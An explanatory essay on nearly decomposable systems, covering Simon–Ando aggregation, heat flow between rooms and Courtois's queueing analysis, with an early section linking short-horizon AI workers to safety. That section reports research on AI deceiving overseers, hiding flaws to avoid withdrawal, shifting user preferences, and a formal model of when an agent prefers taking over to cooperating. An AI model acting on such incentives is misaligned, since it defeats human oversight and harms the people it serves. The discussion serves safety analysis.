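# Fast dynamics within modules and slow dynamics between them in nearly decomposable systems

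## Nearly decomposable systems and the question about short-horizon workers

In a nearly decomposable system, parts interact strongly within groups and weakly, but not negligibly, between groups. The economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando developed the idea in the early 1960s. It helps explain why a chemist can study one molecule, or an economist one industry, without first understanding everything around it. It also bears on the AI safety question of how much long-running work people can hand to AI systems that each plan only a short way ahead.

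### Departments in a firm

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, drew examples from physics, chemistry, economics and offices, where two employees usually interact more if they work in the same department. In an insurance firm, for example, the claims, complaints and renewals departments are each a *module*, a tightly knit group that Simon calls a "subsystem". The *coupling*, ε, is the strength of the links between modules relative to the links inside them. If a claims clerk passes twenty files a week to colleagues in claims and one file every five weeks to somebody elsewhere, ε is about 0.01. If ε were zero, the three departments would operate as separate firms.

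Suppose a hundred files land on one desk in claims. The neighbouring desks take some, then their neighbours do, and in a week or two the fifty piles are about level again. These changes, which happen inside a module and die out soon after a disturbance, are the *fast dynamics*. Moving files within claims doesn't change the department's average pile, because a file that leaves one desk lands on another. Apart from new and finished work, only the trickle of files to other departments changes the average. With ε at 0.01, the departments take roughly a hundred times as long to even out as the desks do, which here means years. The average is a *slow variable*, a quantity that changes only through the weak links between modules.

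Once the piles inside each department are level, a manager needs only one number per department to forecast next year's workload. A description with one variable per module is an *aggregate model*. It holds only after the fast dynamics have settled. On that Monday afternoon, the average for claims would look fine even though one clerk was overloaded.

Simon stated the general result as two propositions. In the short run, each module behaves approximately independently of the others' short-run behavior. In the long run, each module depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Complaints is affected by the total that claims sends over, but not by which claims clerk has the tallest pile. Simon and Ando had published the proof in 1961, illustrating it with heat spreading through an insulated building.

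Real firms seem to have roughly this structure. A Harvard Business School team examined 100 million e-mails and 60 million calendar entries from 30,000 workers at one very large company, and according to CBS News' *New Research*, most of the contact stayed within business units or among peers. Toby Stuart, one of the team, said the researchers were surprised at how little contact crossed the lines between units, functions and office locations. Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman (2013), in *Homophily and Structure in a Formal Organization*, argue that the formal structure largely fixes which contacts the business requires, and that people choose their contacts within those limits. Rare contact is at best a rough sign of weak coupling, though, because one e-mail a month about a price change can matter more to another department than a thousand about the rota.

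An organisation chart does not guarantee near decomposability either. Simon called it "a rather strong property", and he had to make an exception in his own example of the economy, because household consumption has strong links to most industries. A firm's computing department may likewise have strong links to most other departments.

### Why a short horizon looks safer

A *short-horizon worker*, loosely defined, is a person, program or AI system that works briefly and then stops or is replaced. Safety researchers are interested in such AI systems because a long horizon can give a system more reason to seek power or deceive people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that long-term objectives leave more time to gain and use power, and more easily justify a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well until deployment. A system with only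 short-term objectives has weaker reasons to deceive people or hoard resources that become useful only later. Carlsmith adds that a very capable system might still do a lot of harm in a short time. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. They think developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, because tests are unlikely to expose such behavior in them.

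Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an agent that collects a reward r at every time step and that its operators shut down with probability p at each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Cooperating forever is then worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The agent can instead use the present step to take over, losing C in reward but never facing shutdown again, which is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. If C is zero, taking over is worth more only when γ exceeds (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.91 for a 1% chance of shutdown per step. At that same risk, an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up as much as 48 steps' worth of reward to take over. With γ = 0.5, the agent would keep cooperating even if the chance of shutdown were 50% per step.

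The model's assumptions favor the worry, since takeover always succeeds and the agent values only its own reward. But the model does show that a "short" horizon may have to be quite short. The border is already at γ = 0.91, where the weights on all present and future steps add up to only about eleven.

The same logic applies to subtler misbehaviour. For instance, a system could shift what its users want towards things that are easier to supply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence, because they take several steps, and makes others not worth the time they take, but does not remove them all.

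The philosopher Thorstad (2026) disputes the premise in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He grants that power would help with many goals but denies that this tells us much about what agents will do. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks the leading arguments fail to show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. If he is right, short horizons add less safety than their advocates suppose, and their drawbacks matter more in comparison.

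Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists a limited planning horizon among its safer designs, but warns that a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning, which would rule out many of the uses people want. Carlsmith expects demand for such uses, such as running factories and companies, managing scientific experiments, and pursuing political outcomes. People could stay in charge and give short-horizon systems only the sub-tasks, but he expects competition to push towards automating the whole task.

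### What workers might miss between the modules

Near decomposability suggests a way to keep that cost down. If each module runs almost on its own in the short run, perhaps a worker who looks only a short way ahead can run it. In Simon's parable, two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger one, so an interruption undoes only the small piece he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes thousands of times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Hora never needs to concentrate for long. However, the parable leaves out problems that develop slowly between modules, because in it sound subassemblies always make a sound watch.

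In the insurance firm they might not. Suppose each of the fifty claims clerks sends one stray file to complaints every five weeks, and nothing comes back. That adds ten files a week, or one for each of the ten people in complaints. Suppose also that temps who stay a week staff both departments. A temp in complaints starts with a pile of 40 files and leaves 41, but the pile already varies by five or six files from day to day. After two years each pile has grown to 144 files, though no temp has failed any standard that a week's work could test.

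The hypothesis is that this happens generally, and that people can hand local work to short-horizon workers who do it well while effects that none of them sees accumulate between the modules. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that training chatbots on human ratings of single responses steers them towards what helps or pleases at the moment and leaves out delayed and cumulative consequences. The paper treats myopia as a flaw, whereas the safety researchers above treat it as a feature. The two views are compatible, because a model that can't plan far enough ahead to plot may also fail to notice a trend.

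The hypothesis often comes with a stronger claim, that only somebody who stays for the whole project can catch such effects. Simon's remarks on organisations suggest something similar. He reports the general belief that more senior executives plan further ahead, and thinks it probable that their interactions with one another also last longer and happen less often. That would leave a few far-sighted people at the top responsible for the slow variables. If this arrangement is necessary, a developer who wants long projects done must build, somewhere in the system, the kind of agent that worries Cohen and colleagues. If it is only a habit of firms, the developer may be able to use the safer design, with short-horizon workers throughout, with little loss.

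### Short memory, myopic objective, short task

"Short horizon" covers three properties that don't always occur together. A worker has a *short memory* if it starts with no memory of earlier work and retains no memory of its own work afterward. It has a *myopic objective* if its goal counts only results within a short period, regardless of what it remembers. It has a *short task* if its assignment takes little time, as in the Google DeepMind researchers' proposal that AI systems do only well-scoped jobs with clearly limited resources.

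A worker without memory may still care about the distant future, just as a temp who leaves on Friday can want the firm to be solvent in ten years. For AI systems, the relevant period is the *episode*, a run of actions that share one reward in training. The post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* contrasts systems that want reward in the current episode with systems that want it for every copy of the same model. A copy of the second kind might last an hour and remember nothing, yet still have reason to help later copies and to hide whatever might get the model withdrawn. Among near-future systems that pursue reward for its own sake, the post puts 55% on the narrower aim and 45% on the wider one. These are one post's guesses, but they are reason enough not to assume that a short-lived system has only short-term goals.

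The reverse combination is equally possible. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans only N steps ahead although it goes on acting indefinitely. Such an agent can use everything it has learned to do well in the next N steps. A human equivalent is a claims clerk with thirty years' service whose bonus depends on the size of his pile of files this Friday. He uses his knowledge of where awkward files end up to shrink the pile, by sending them to complaints.

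Short tasks can have long consequences. Someone may draft a ten-year maintenance plan in an afternoon and care only whether the boss approves the draft. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith makes this point about AI systems that receive reward step by step. Such a system can serve a supervisor's long-term goal while aiming, at each step, only at that step's reward, and he suggests thinking of it as "a succession of distinct agents".

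It also matters what the system treats as one episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward arrives after one small job, the episode contains too few actions to seize control, but a system that regards its entire deployment as one episode has plenty. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the term *myopic optimisation* for training in which only the reward for the next action counts, which amounts to setting γ to zero. This removes an incentive to set things up for later, but they note that an agent can still come out of such training with behaviour that works over longer spans, much as a language model that learned to predict one token at a time writes coherent paragraphs.

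### Keeping track of a slow variable

If the complaints department is filling up at one file per desk per week, the firm can find out in several ways. One is a *persistent record*, meaning stored information that outlasts each worker, such as a log, a suite of software tests, or a program's code. A sheet on the wall listing the average pile each Friday would be enough. A temp who reads that the figure was 40 two years ago and is 144 now has learned about the slow variable without having been there to watch it change. But somebody had to choose the right quantity to record, and a sheet showing files closed per day might look fine throughout. The reader also needs a reason to act, which the clerk with the Friday bonus lacks.

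A *periodic reviewer* is a worker, possibly a short-lived one, who inspects the whole system at long intervals. For example, someone from head office could spend one day a year counting the piles in every department. A different person could come each time, because a gap between 40 in claims and 144 in complaints is visible in a single visit, even if no one kept last year's count. The visits can be rare compared with the fast dynamics, as long as they are frequent compared with the time the slow variable takes to do damage.

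Or the firm can rely on a *persistent agent*, a single decision-maker that keeps its memory and goals for the whole project, such as a managing director who stays for twenty years. Such a director may notice something nobody thought to write down, and may accept a bad year in claims to get better results over the decade. Both abilities are useful, but an AI system that had them would have the long memory and long-term objective that myopia is meant to prevent.

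Most organisations have some of each, so when a slow problem is discovered, it is hard to say what revealed it. For every case that follows, from the insulated building to AI agents on projects lasting weeks, we therefore need to ask in which sense the workers' horizon was short, and whether a record, a reviewer or a persistent agent was present.

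## An insulated building: the Simon–Ando theorem with numbers

The outside walls of the building in Simon's example let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out very uneven, then after several hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

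The example first appeared in Ando and Simon (1961), *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. Economists often study one market while ignoring its weaker ties to the rest of the economy, and the paper offers a justification for this. Simon based his two propositions about the short run and the long run on its theorem.

### Two rooms, four thermometers

The smallest building that shows the effect has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The cubicles stand in a row, A1, A2, B1, B2, so only A2 and B1 touch the wall between the rooms. Heat flows between neighbours in proportion to their temperature difference. The exchange rate within a room is 1 per hour, so a cubicle one degree warmer than its neighbour initially cools at one degree per hour while the neighbour warms at the same rate. The rate through the wall is 0.01 per hour, so the coupling ε is 0.01. The cubicles start at 30,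 20, 14 and 16 degrees, which gives an average of 25 degrees in room A and 15 in room B.

| Hours | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Gap between room averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | 20.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 25.65 | 24.26 | 14.92 | 15.16 | 9.92 |
| 3 | 24.90 | 24.83 | 15.16 | 15.12 | 9.73 |
| 99 | 21.88 | 21.86 | 18.14 | 18.12 | 3.74 |
| 300 | 20.25 | 20.25 | 19.75 | 19.75 | 0.51 |

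Within a room, one cubicle cools as the other warms, so the difference between them decays at about 2 per hour and shrinks by some 86% in the first hour. Heat passes through the wall far more slowly. When room A is ten degrees warmer than room B, the loss through the wall would cool A2 by 0.1 degrees an hour on its own. Room A's two cubicles share that loss, so A's average falls by 0.05 degrees an hour while B's rises by the same amount. The gap between the averages therefore shrinks by about 1% an hour. It takes 70 hours to halve and twelve and a half days to fall to half a degree.

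Simon points out that one thermometer per room is enough after the first few hours. The aggregate model has just two variables, the room averages a and b. The first falls at 0.005(a − b) degrees per hour and the second rises at the same rate. The model predicts a gap of 9.70 degrees after 3 hours and 3.72 after 99. The full calculation with four cubicles gives 9.73 and 3.74, so dropping half the variables introduces an error of only two or three hundredths of a degree.

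### The matrix and its time scales

A matrix, or table of coefficients, relates the four temperatures to their rates of change. Each row lists how much one cubicle's rate of change depends on the temperature of each cubicle, including its own.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | −1.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 0.01 | −1.01 | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

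The large entries fill two square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and no entry outside the blocks is bigger than 0.01. Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, write such a matrix as P = P* + εC, where P* describes the same building with a perfectly insulating wall between the rooms and C is the pattern of the links that wall would cut.

The time scales come from temperature patterns that keep their shape as they fade. Each such pattern is an *eigenvector* of the matrix, and its *eigenvalue* is the rate at which it changes, negative if the pattern fades. Any set of starting temperatures is a mixture of the building's four patterns.

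| Pattern | Eigenvalue, perfect wall | Eigenvalue, leaky wall |
|---|---|---|
| All four cubicles equally warm | 0 | 0 |
| Room A warm, room B cool | 0 | −0.00995 |
| A1 and B2 warm, A2 and B1 cool | −2 | −2 |
| A1 and B1 warm, A2 and B2 cool | −2 | −2.01005 |

The table also shows why the theorem holds. If the wall between the rooms were perfect, each room would keep its heat for ever, so each contributes one eigenvalue of exactly zero. A small change in a matrix's entries causes only a small change in its eigenvalues, and in this building a leak of 0.01 can't shift any of them by more than 0.02. One of the two zeros moves to about −0.01, while the other stays at zero because the outside walls still let no heat out. The two eigenvalues for patterns inside the rooms hardly move from −2, so the fast changes are about 200 times faster than the slow one. A building with fifty such rooms would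 have fifty eigenvalues at or near zero, and the rest would be much further away.

The leak also keeps the temperature within each room slightly uneven. While the gap is ten degrees, A2 loses 0.1 degrees an hour through the wall, which A1 doesn't touch. The two cubicles can cool together only if A1 is about 0.05 degrees warmer, so that it supplies half the lost heat through the partition. The rooms therefore stay close to internal equilibrium for the whole two weeks but never quite reach it.

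Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, give a compact modern statement of the theorem for random walks. For given modules and any error tolerance, there is a weak enough coupling and a time T such that three things hold. Until T, treating the modules as isolated keeps the error within the tolerance. At all times, an aggregate model gives the module totals to within the tolerance. After T, multiplying each module's total by a fixed pattern recovers its individual parts. In the two rooms, that pattern is half and half.

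The piles in the claims department evened out, but a module at internal equilibrium only has to keep its proportions fixed. Iwasaki and Bhandari give an example with four species, in which *a* mainly preys on *b* and *c* mainly on *d*, with weak links between the pairs. The numbers in the first pair soon settle into a fixed proportion, about 32% *a* and 68% *b*, after which the pair's total is enough to recover both.

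They also require every module's internal changes, apart from its slowest one, to die out faster than the slow variable of any module changes. Suppose the building had a third room with thick partitions, whose cubicles exchanged heat at only 0.005 per hour. The room's average temperature would start to change long before its cubicles had evened out, so one thermometer reading could not represent the whole room. Iwasaki and Bhandari represent such a module with two or more variables in the aggregate model.

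### The four stages

The building passes through the four stages that Iwasaki and Bhandari describe. In the short-run dynamics, which take about three hours, the temperature evens out within each room. In the short-run equilibrium that follows, each room has a uniform temperature, and its average has not yet changed enough to matter. How long this stage lasts depends on how much error is acceptable. With a perfectly insulating wall, room A would stay at 25 degrees, and that prediction is off by half a degree after about eleven hours. In the long-run dynamics, the room averages approach each other, and the two cubicles in each room change temperature together. Finally, every cubicle settles at 20 degrees.

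Shpak, Stadler and colleagues point out in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* that the system can be simplified in different ways at different stages. During the first three hours, an observer can study room A without knowing anything about room B, but needs a thermometer in each of A's cubicles. Between roughly hours 3 and 11, one thermometer in one room is enough. After that, the observer needs one thermometer in each room.

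The original argument uses eigenvalues. Hartfiel's *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (1996) gives what he called a qualitative proof, which establishes the order of events but not the size of the errors, which Courtois had estimated in the 1970s. Hartfiel's proof concerns stochastic matrices, in which each row is a set of probabilities that add up to one. For the building, a row gives the chances that a small parcel of heat from one cubicle will be in each of the four cubicles an hour later. Multiplying the matrix by itself repeatedly gives the chances after more hours.

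Hartfiel describes how the rows inside each diagonal block of these matrix powers first become identical. After three hours, a parcel that began in A1 has a 49.6% chance of being in A1 and a 49.1% chance of being in A2. For a parcel that began in A2, both chances are 49.1%. The temperatures still show which room the heat came from, but almost nothing about which cubicle. After that, the blocks in the same column become multiples of one another, until a parcel from anywhere has a 25% chance of being in any cubicle. An observer who arrives after the first few hours therefore loses almost nothing by not knowing how the heat was spread inside the room.

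### Observers on three-hour shifts

Now suppose that a succession of observers watches room A. Each stays for three hours, calculates the room's average temperature to the nearest half degree, and leaves without telling the next observer anything. Their objective hardly matters yet, since they only watch. They keep no log, nobody reviews their work, and no agent stays from one shift to the next.

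The first observer sees A1 fall from 30 degrees to 25 and A2 climb from 20 to 25. Every later observer sees a room that seems to be at rest. The average falls by 0.14 degrees during the second shift and by 0.06 during the thirty-third. In 27 of the 33 shifts, the rounded average is the same at the end as at the start. In the other six, it drops by one mark, which an observer could equally attribute to a reading that lies between two marks. Over the 99 hours, the average falls from 25 degrees to 21.9.

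The observers would detect this within a day if they kept a written log. Suppose each one writes down the rounded average at the end of the shift. Each entry can be off by up to a quarter of a degree, so only a recorded fall of more than half a degree proves that the average really fell. The sixth entry, after 18 hours, is 24.0, one degree below the 25.0 at the start.

The observers could also do without a log if they compared the two rooms, as the visitor from head office did. An observer who also knew that the wall leaks at 0.01 per hour could forecast the next two weeks from a single reading of both temperatures, because in this building the present temperatures determine all later ones. *Stochastic Data Clustering* (Meyer and Wessell, 2010) says that Simon and Ando wanted to do something similar for economies, predicting the long-term equilibrium from short-term observations alone.

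The difficulty for a newcomer is finding the rate of 0.01, because nobody can measure it in three hours with a thermometer that reads to half a degree. Somebody must compare readings from several shifts, which takes either a log or a longer stay. Once the rate is known, the persistent record can be very short, since a slip of paper with the rate on it can replace the whole log.

### What it takes for a slow effect to pile up

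The slow change in this building goes unnoticed, but its effect is limited. The temperature gap between the rooms starts at ten degrees and shrinks. No cubicle ever gets warmer than 30 degrees or colder than 14, and if the building is left alone for a month, it ends at 20 degrees throughout. Somebody who wanted room A at 25 will find that it settles five degrees too cold. For the damage to keep growing, something must keep pushing the slow variable in one direction, or growth in the slow variable must cause further growth.

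A constant push is easy to work out. Let g be the size of some temperature difference, λ the rate at which it decays and u the push, in degrees per hour. Then

dg/dt = −λg + u.

The difference stops growing when the decay cancels the push, at g = u/λ. The same push therefore produces a larger final difference when the decay is slower. A push of 0.05 degrees an hour produces a final difference of 5 degrees between the rooms, where λ is 0.01, and 0.025 degrees between two cubicles in the same room, where λ is 2.

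The average temperature of the whole building rises without limit under steady heating. The outside walls are perfect insulators, so no heat escapes and λ is zero.

| A push of 0.05 degrees per hour on | After one shift | After 99 hours | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| the difference inside a room | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| the gap between the rooms | 0.15 | 3.1 | 5 |
| the average of the whole building | 0.15 | 4.95 | no limit |

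None of these would show up on a half-degree thermometer during one shift, so an observer who tested a new heater for three hours would find it harmless in all three places. By then the push inside the room has had its full effect, but the gap between the rooms has moved only 3% of the way to its final offset. A short test is therefore reliable for fast differences but badly understates the effect on slow ones.

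The stray files in the insurance firm are like heat in the sealed building. They keep coming however high the piles are, so nothing brings the piles down. If the complaints staff sent back a share of the files on their desks, the piles would grow for a while and then level off.

The effect of small errors depends on whether successive workers err in the same direction. Suppose each worker pushes the gap by 0.05 degrees an hour during a shift, in a direction chosen at random. The pushes largely cancel, and the gap typically strays about 0.6 degrees from where it would otherwise be. If all the workers push in the same direction, the gap goes to 5 degrees. A slow variable is therefore a greater risk to a firm whose temps all come from one agency, with the same training and habits, than to a firm whose temps each have their own bad habits.

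An unstable slow variable can grow without an outside push. Suppose the electrician crossed the wires, so that each room's thermostat controls the other room's heating. If room B is a little too cold, its thermostat heats room A instead. B stays cold, so its thermostat keeps heating A. Suppose this widens the temperature gap between the rooms by 2% per hour, while the leak through the wall narrows it by 1%. The gap then grows by 1% an hour, so a gap of a tenth of a degree, too small to read, becomes ten degrees in 19 days. Even then, each room's average temperature changes by only about 0.15 degrees in a shift, too little for the observers on duty to notice.

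The stages alone don't rule this out. Iwasaki and Bhandari assume that every eigenvalue is negative, which means that every disturbance eventually fades. For a real organisation or machine, somebody has to check that assumption.

Observers can shrink the gap without remembering anything or planning ahead, but they have to look at the other room and care about the difference. Suppose every observer can see both thermometers and runs the heating to close a tenth of the gap each hour. With the constant push of 0.05 degrees still acting, the decay rate rises from 0.01 to 0.11, and the final offset falls from 5 degrees to about 0.45.

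### Holding other things equal

An observer in room A might know about the wall and still treat room B as a fixed background at 15 degrees. Economists do the same when they study one country and take the rest of the world as given, an assumption they call *ceteris paribus*, or "other things equal". Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, examine when this assumption is safe. Their concern is that the things taken as given may respond to the thing under study. As room A cools, it warms room B, and a warmer B slows the cooling of A.

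Holding B fixed at 15 degrees ignores this feedback, and the resulting error in the forecast for room A's average temperature grows with time. After three hours the forecast is 24.85 degrees and the true value is 24.86, and the assumption stays nearly perfect over a work shift. After 99 hours the forecast is 21.1 and the true value is 21.9, which is still tolerable. In the long run the forecast is 15 and the true value is 20.

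The theorem applies only if the links are "sufficiently weak", and Fisher and Ando explain that this phrase has meaning only once one chooses a standard of accuracy. For any standard short of perfection, some coupling above zero is weak enough to meet it. Meyer and Wessell likewise give no cut-off below which a matrix counts as nearly uncoupled. They treat their measure as a way to compare different systems, or different ways of dividing up the same system.

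Fisher and Ando also report a second theorem, which they proved in a companion paper, for systems where the links are strong in one direction and weak in the other. Suppose B is a cupboard opening off a large hall, A, and the hall takes a hundred times as much heat to warm by a degree as the cupboard does. The hall starts at 25 degrees and the cupboard at 15. If the cupboard warms at a rate of 0.5 degrees per hour for each degree of difference between them, it is nearly as warm as the hall by the end of a working day, while the hall has cooled by only a tenth of a degree. Setting the cupboard's effect on the hall to zero therefore introduces almost no error, though predicting the cupboard's temperature still requires knowing the hall's.

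They call only this lopsided kind of system "nearly decomposable", and they call a system with weak links in both directions "nearly completely decomposable". For both kinds, an aggregate model works long before the whole system settles.

One of Fisher and Ando's examples concerns political parties that exchange voters. Minor parties lose voters to the major ones and win few of them back. The minor parties' strengths relative to one another are then almost what they would be if those parties formed a separate political system. Fisher and Ando admit in a note that they have made this sound more paradoxical than it is. A minor party that loses many voters to the major ones also keeps fewer of its own, which one can see even when studying the minor parties in isolation.

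### What the theorem takes for granted

The heat equations are linear, so twice the gap drives twice the flow. Strictly, as Fisher and Ando acknowledge, both theorems hold only for linear relations. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, soon obtained similar long-run results for one class of nonlinear systems, so linearity isn't always essential. But such results don't extend to every nonlinear system. Shpak and colleagues looked for fast and slow stages in evolving populations and found them under a wide range of conditions when mutations are rare. When parents' genes recombine in their offspring, which makes the equations harder to put in linear form, the conditions for these stages seemed difficult to satisfy.

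Nonlinearity matters for slow drift because harm often begins only past a threshold. A room that loses 0.05 degrees an hour causes no trouble for weeks, and then the pipes freeze. The linear model would predict the temperature correctly until then, but it would not predict the freezing because it doesn't include the pipes.

The theorem also assumes that the links don't change. If somebody props open a door between A2 and B1, so that heat passes between them as easily as it does inside a room, the slowest decay rate rises from 0.01 to about 0.59. That is no longer far below the other two rates, 2 and 3.4. The gap then shrinks by 85% in one three-hour shift, which would take eight days with the door shut. An observer who only reads thermometers can't cause this, but many workers change the links between modules in the ordinary course of their jobs, as a clerk does by starting to copy another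 department into every e-mail.

Finally, one must know where the modules are to use the theorem. Yu and colleagues object that it requires every part of the system to belong to exactly one module, and all the modules to settle before any of them leaks much. They see little reason to expect a large, varied network to meet these conditions, and they propose a local version that judges one module at a time. How weak the coupling must be also depends on the details of every block, so one has to know the whole system before applying the theorem.

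A wrong partition can hide the slow variable completely. Suppose the observers have no floor plan and group A1 with B2, and A2 with B1. The averages of these groups start at 23 and 17 degrees. Three hours later both are within a hundredth of a degree of 20, and they stay there. A log of the two averages would show 20.0 in every entry for the next four days, while the difference between the real rooms fell from nearly ten degrees to less than four. The log would be accurate, but adding entries or using better thermometers wouldn't make it reveal that difference.

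Meyer and Wessell use the theorem in reverse to find the partition. They run a system forward from some starting point and look for elements whose values become and stay nearly equal. In the building, the four readings after three hours are 24.9, 24.8, 15.2 and 15.1, so anyone who sees all four can tell which cubicles share a room. The method would fail if the two rooms happened to start with the same average temperature, because all four thermometers would then agree within hours. If a disturbance later made the rooms differ, the observers would not know which readings to average together.

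## A time-shared computer: how good the approximation is and when it fails

Pierre-Jacques Courtois, a computer scientist who discussed near decomposability with Simon at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the theorem to computers that run several programs at once. *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models* (Courtois, 1971) analyses a hypothetical machine that about twenty people share from terminals. Unlike the building, this machine has a threshold number of programs in memory, above which it spends nearly all its time moving data instead of computing. The theorem still applies because the equations here describe the probability of each number of programs, and they are linear even though the machine's speed isn't proportional to the number of programs.

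### Fast paging and slow users

The machine stores programs in *pages* of 1,024 words. Its fast main memory holds 48 pages, and the rest stay on a rotating store that turns once every 20 milliseconds. When a program needs a page that isn't in main memory, it waits while the processor works on another program. Courtois took his figures for users and programs from the Q-32, an early time-sharing system. An instruction there took about five microseconds. A request needed 1.39 seconds of processor time on average, and users paused for about 32 seconds after each answer before sending another request.

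The fast dynamics are therefore the movement of pages between the two memories. The slow variable is the *congestion*, the number of requests the machine has received but not finished. It changes only when a user sends a request or a program ends.

Courtois solves the fast level first. He fixes the number of programs in main memory, say at three, and assumes that no request arrives and no program ends. He then calculates how often at least one of the three is ready to use the processor, which is otherwise idle. After repeating this for every possible number of programs, he treats the processor and both memories as one server whose speed depends on that number. The slow level then consists of only this server and the terminals, and solving it gives the long-run probability of each number of programs. A machine with more layers of storage needs more rounds, each of which treats the layers below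 as a single server.

The approximation works only if pages move much more often than requests arrive. Courtois compares the lowest possible page rate with the highest possible request rate and concludes that the number of terminals must be well below about 300. With 20 terminals, the request rate is no more than about a sixteenth of the lowest page rate, so the coupling is at most about 0.06.

Courtois also thought this test could guide the design of operating systems. Edsger Dijkstra had proposed building them in layers, each hiding some detail of the hardware from the layers above. Courtois argued that the fastest and most frequently used hardware belongs at the bottom. Designers could then evaluate each layer before writing the ones above it.

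### An eight-state example

A *Markov chain* is a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. It is *nearly completely decomposable* if its states fall into groups that it seldom leaves. Specialists still test their methods on an eight-state example called the Courtois matrix, which appears in Dayar and Stewart's *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*. Each row of the matrix lists the probabilities of the next state.

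| From | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.85 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| **2** | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.249 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| **3** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0996 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2995 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| **5** | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.399 | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| **6** | 0 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.6 | 0.2499 | 0.15 |
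| **7** | 0.00003 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0999 |
| **8** | 0 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.1999 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

States 1 to 3 form module A, states 4 and 5 form module B, and states 6 to 8 form module C. The chain leaves its module with probability at most 0.001 per step, so ε is 0.001. Differences inside the modules fade within about 20 steps, but an imbalance between C and the other two modules takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

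The first step is to cut the links between modules. Each state's probability of leaving its module is added to its probability of staying put, which rises to 0.851 for state 1. In isolation, module A spends 40.2% of its time in state 1, 41.7% in state 2 and 18.2% in state 3. Module B spends 57.1% and 42.9% of its time in its two states, and module C spends 24.1%, 55.6% and 20.4% in its three.

The second step builds the aggregate model from these shares. The chain moves from A to B with probability 0.0009 if it is in state 1 or 2, and 0.0003 if it is in state 3. The weighted average is 0.818 × 0.0009 + 0.182 × 0.0003, or about 0.00079. The same calculation gives 0.00061 for moves from B to A. Repeating it for the remaining links gives a chain with three states instead of eight. This smaller chain spends 22.25% of its time in A, 27.75% in B and 50% in C.

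Finally, one multiplies each module's total by the shares inside it. State 1, for instance, gets 0.402 × 0.2225, or about 0.0894.

| State | Approximate probability | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08937 | 0.08928 |
| 2 | 0.09271 | 0.09276 |
| 3 | 0.04045 | 0.04049 |
| 4 | 0.15850 | 0.15853 |
| 5 | 0.11898 | 0.11894 |
| 6 | 0.12037 | 0.12039 |
| 7 | 0.27781 | 0.27780 |
| 8 | 0.10182 | 0.10182 |

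No estimate is off by much more than one part in a thousand.

### What the error depends on

The error comes from cutting the links between modules. In the simplified chain, a move out of a module becomes a stay in the same state, whereas the real chain visits another module and may return to a different state. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, relates the accuracy of the approximation to the coupling ε, the modules' *conditioning* (how much a module's internal shares shift when its probabilities change slightly) and their *indecomposability* (how far a module is from splitting into separate parts). Courtois and Louchard (1976) extended the analysis to the eigenvalues, and so to the speed of the slow changes.

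For given modules, the error is roughly proportional to ε, though Truffet adds that it is zero for some networks of queues. If every link between modules in the example becomes a hundred times stronger, ε rises to 0.1. The approximate answer doesn't change, because the shares inside the modules and the ratios between the links stay the same. But the exact probability of state 1 falls to 0.0829, so the error for that state grows from 0.1% to about 8%.

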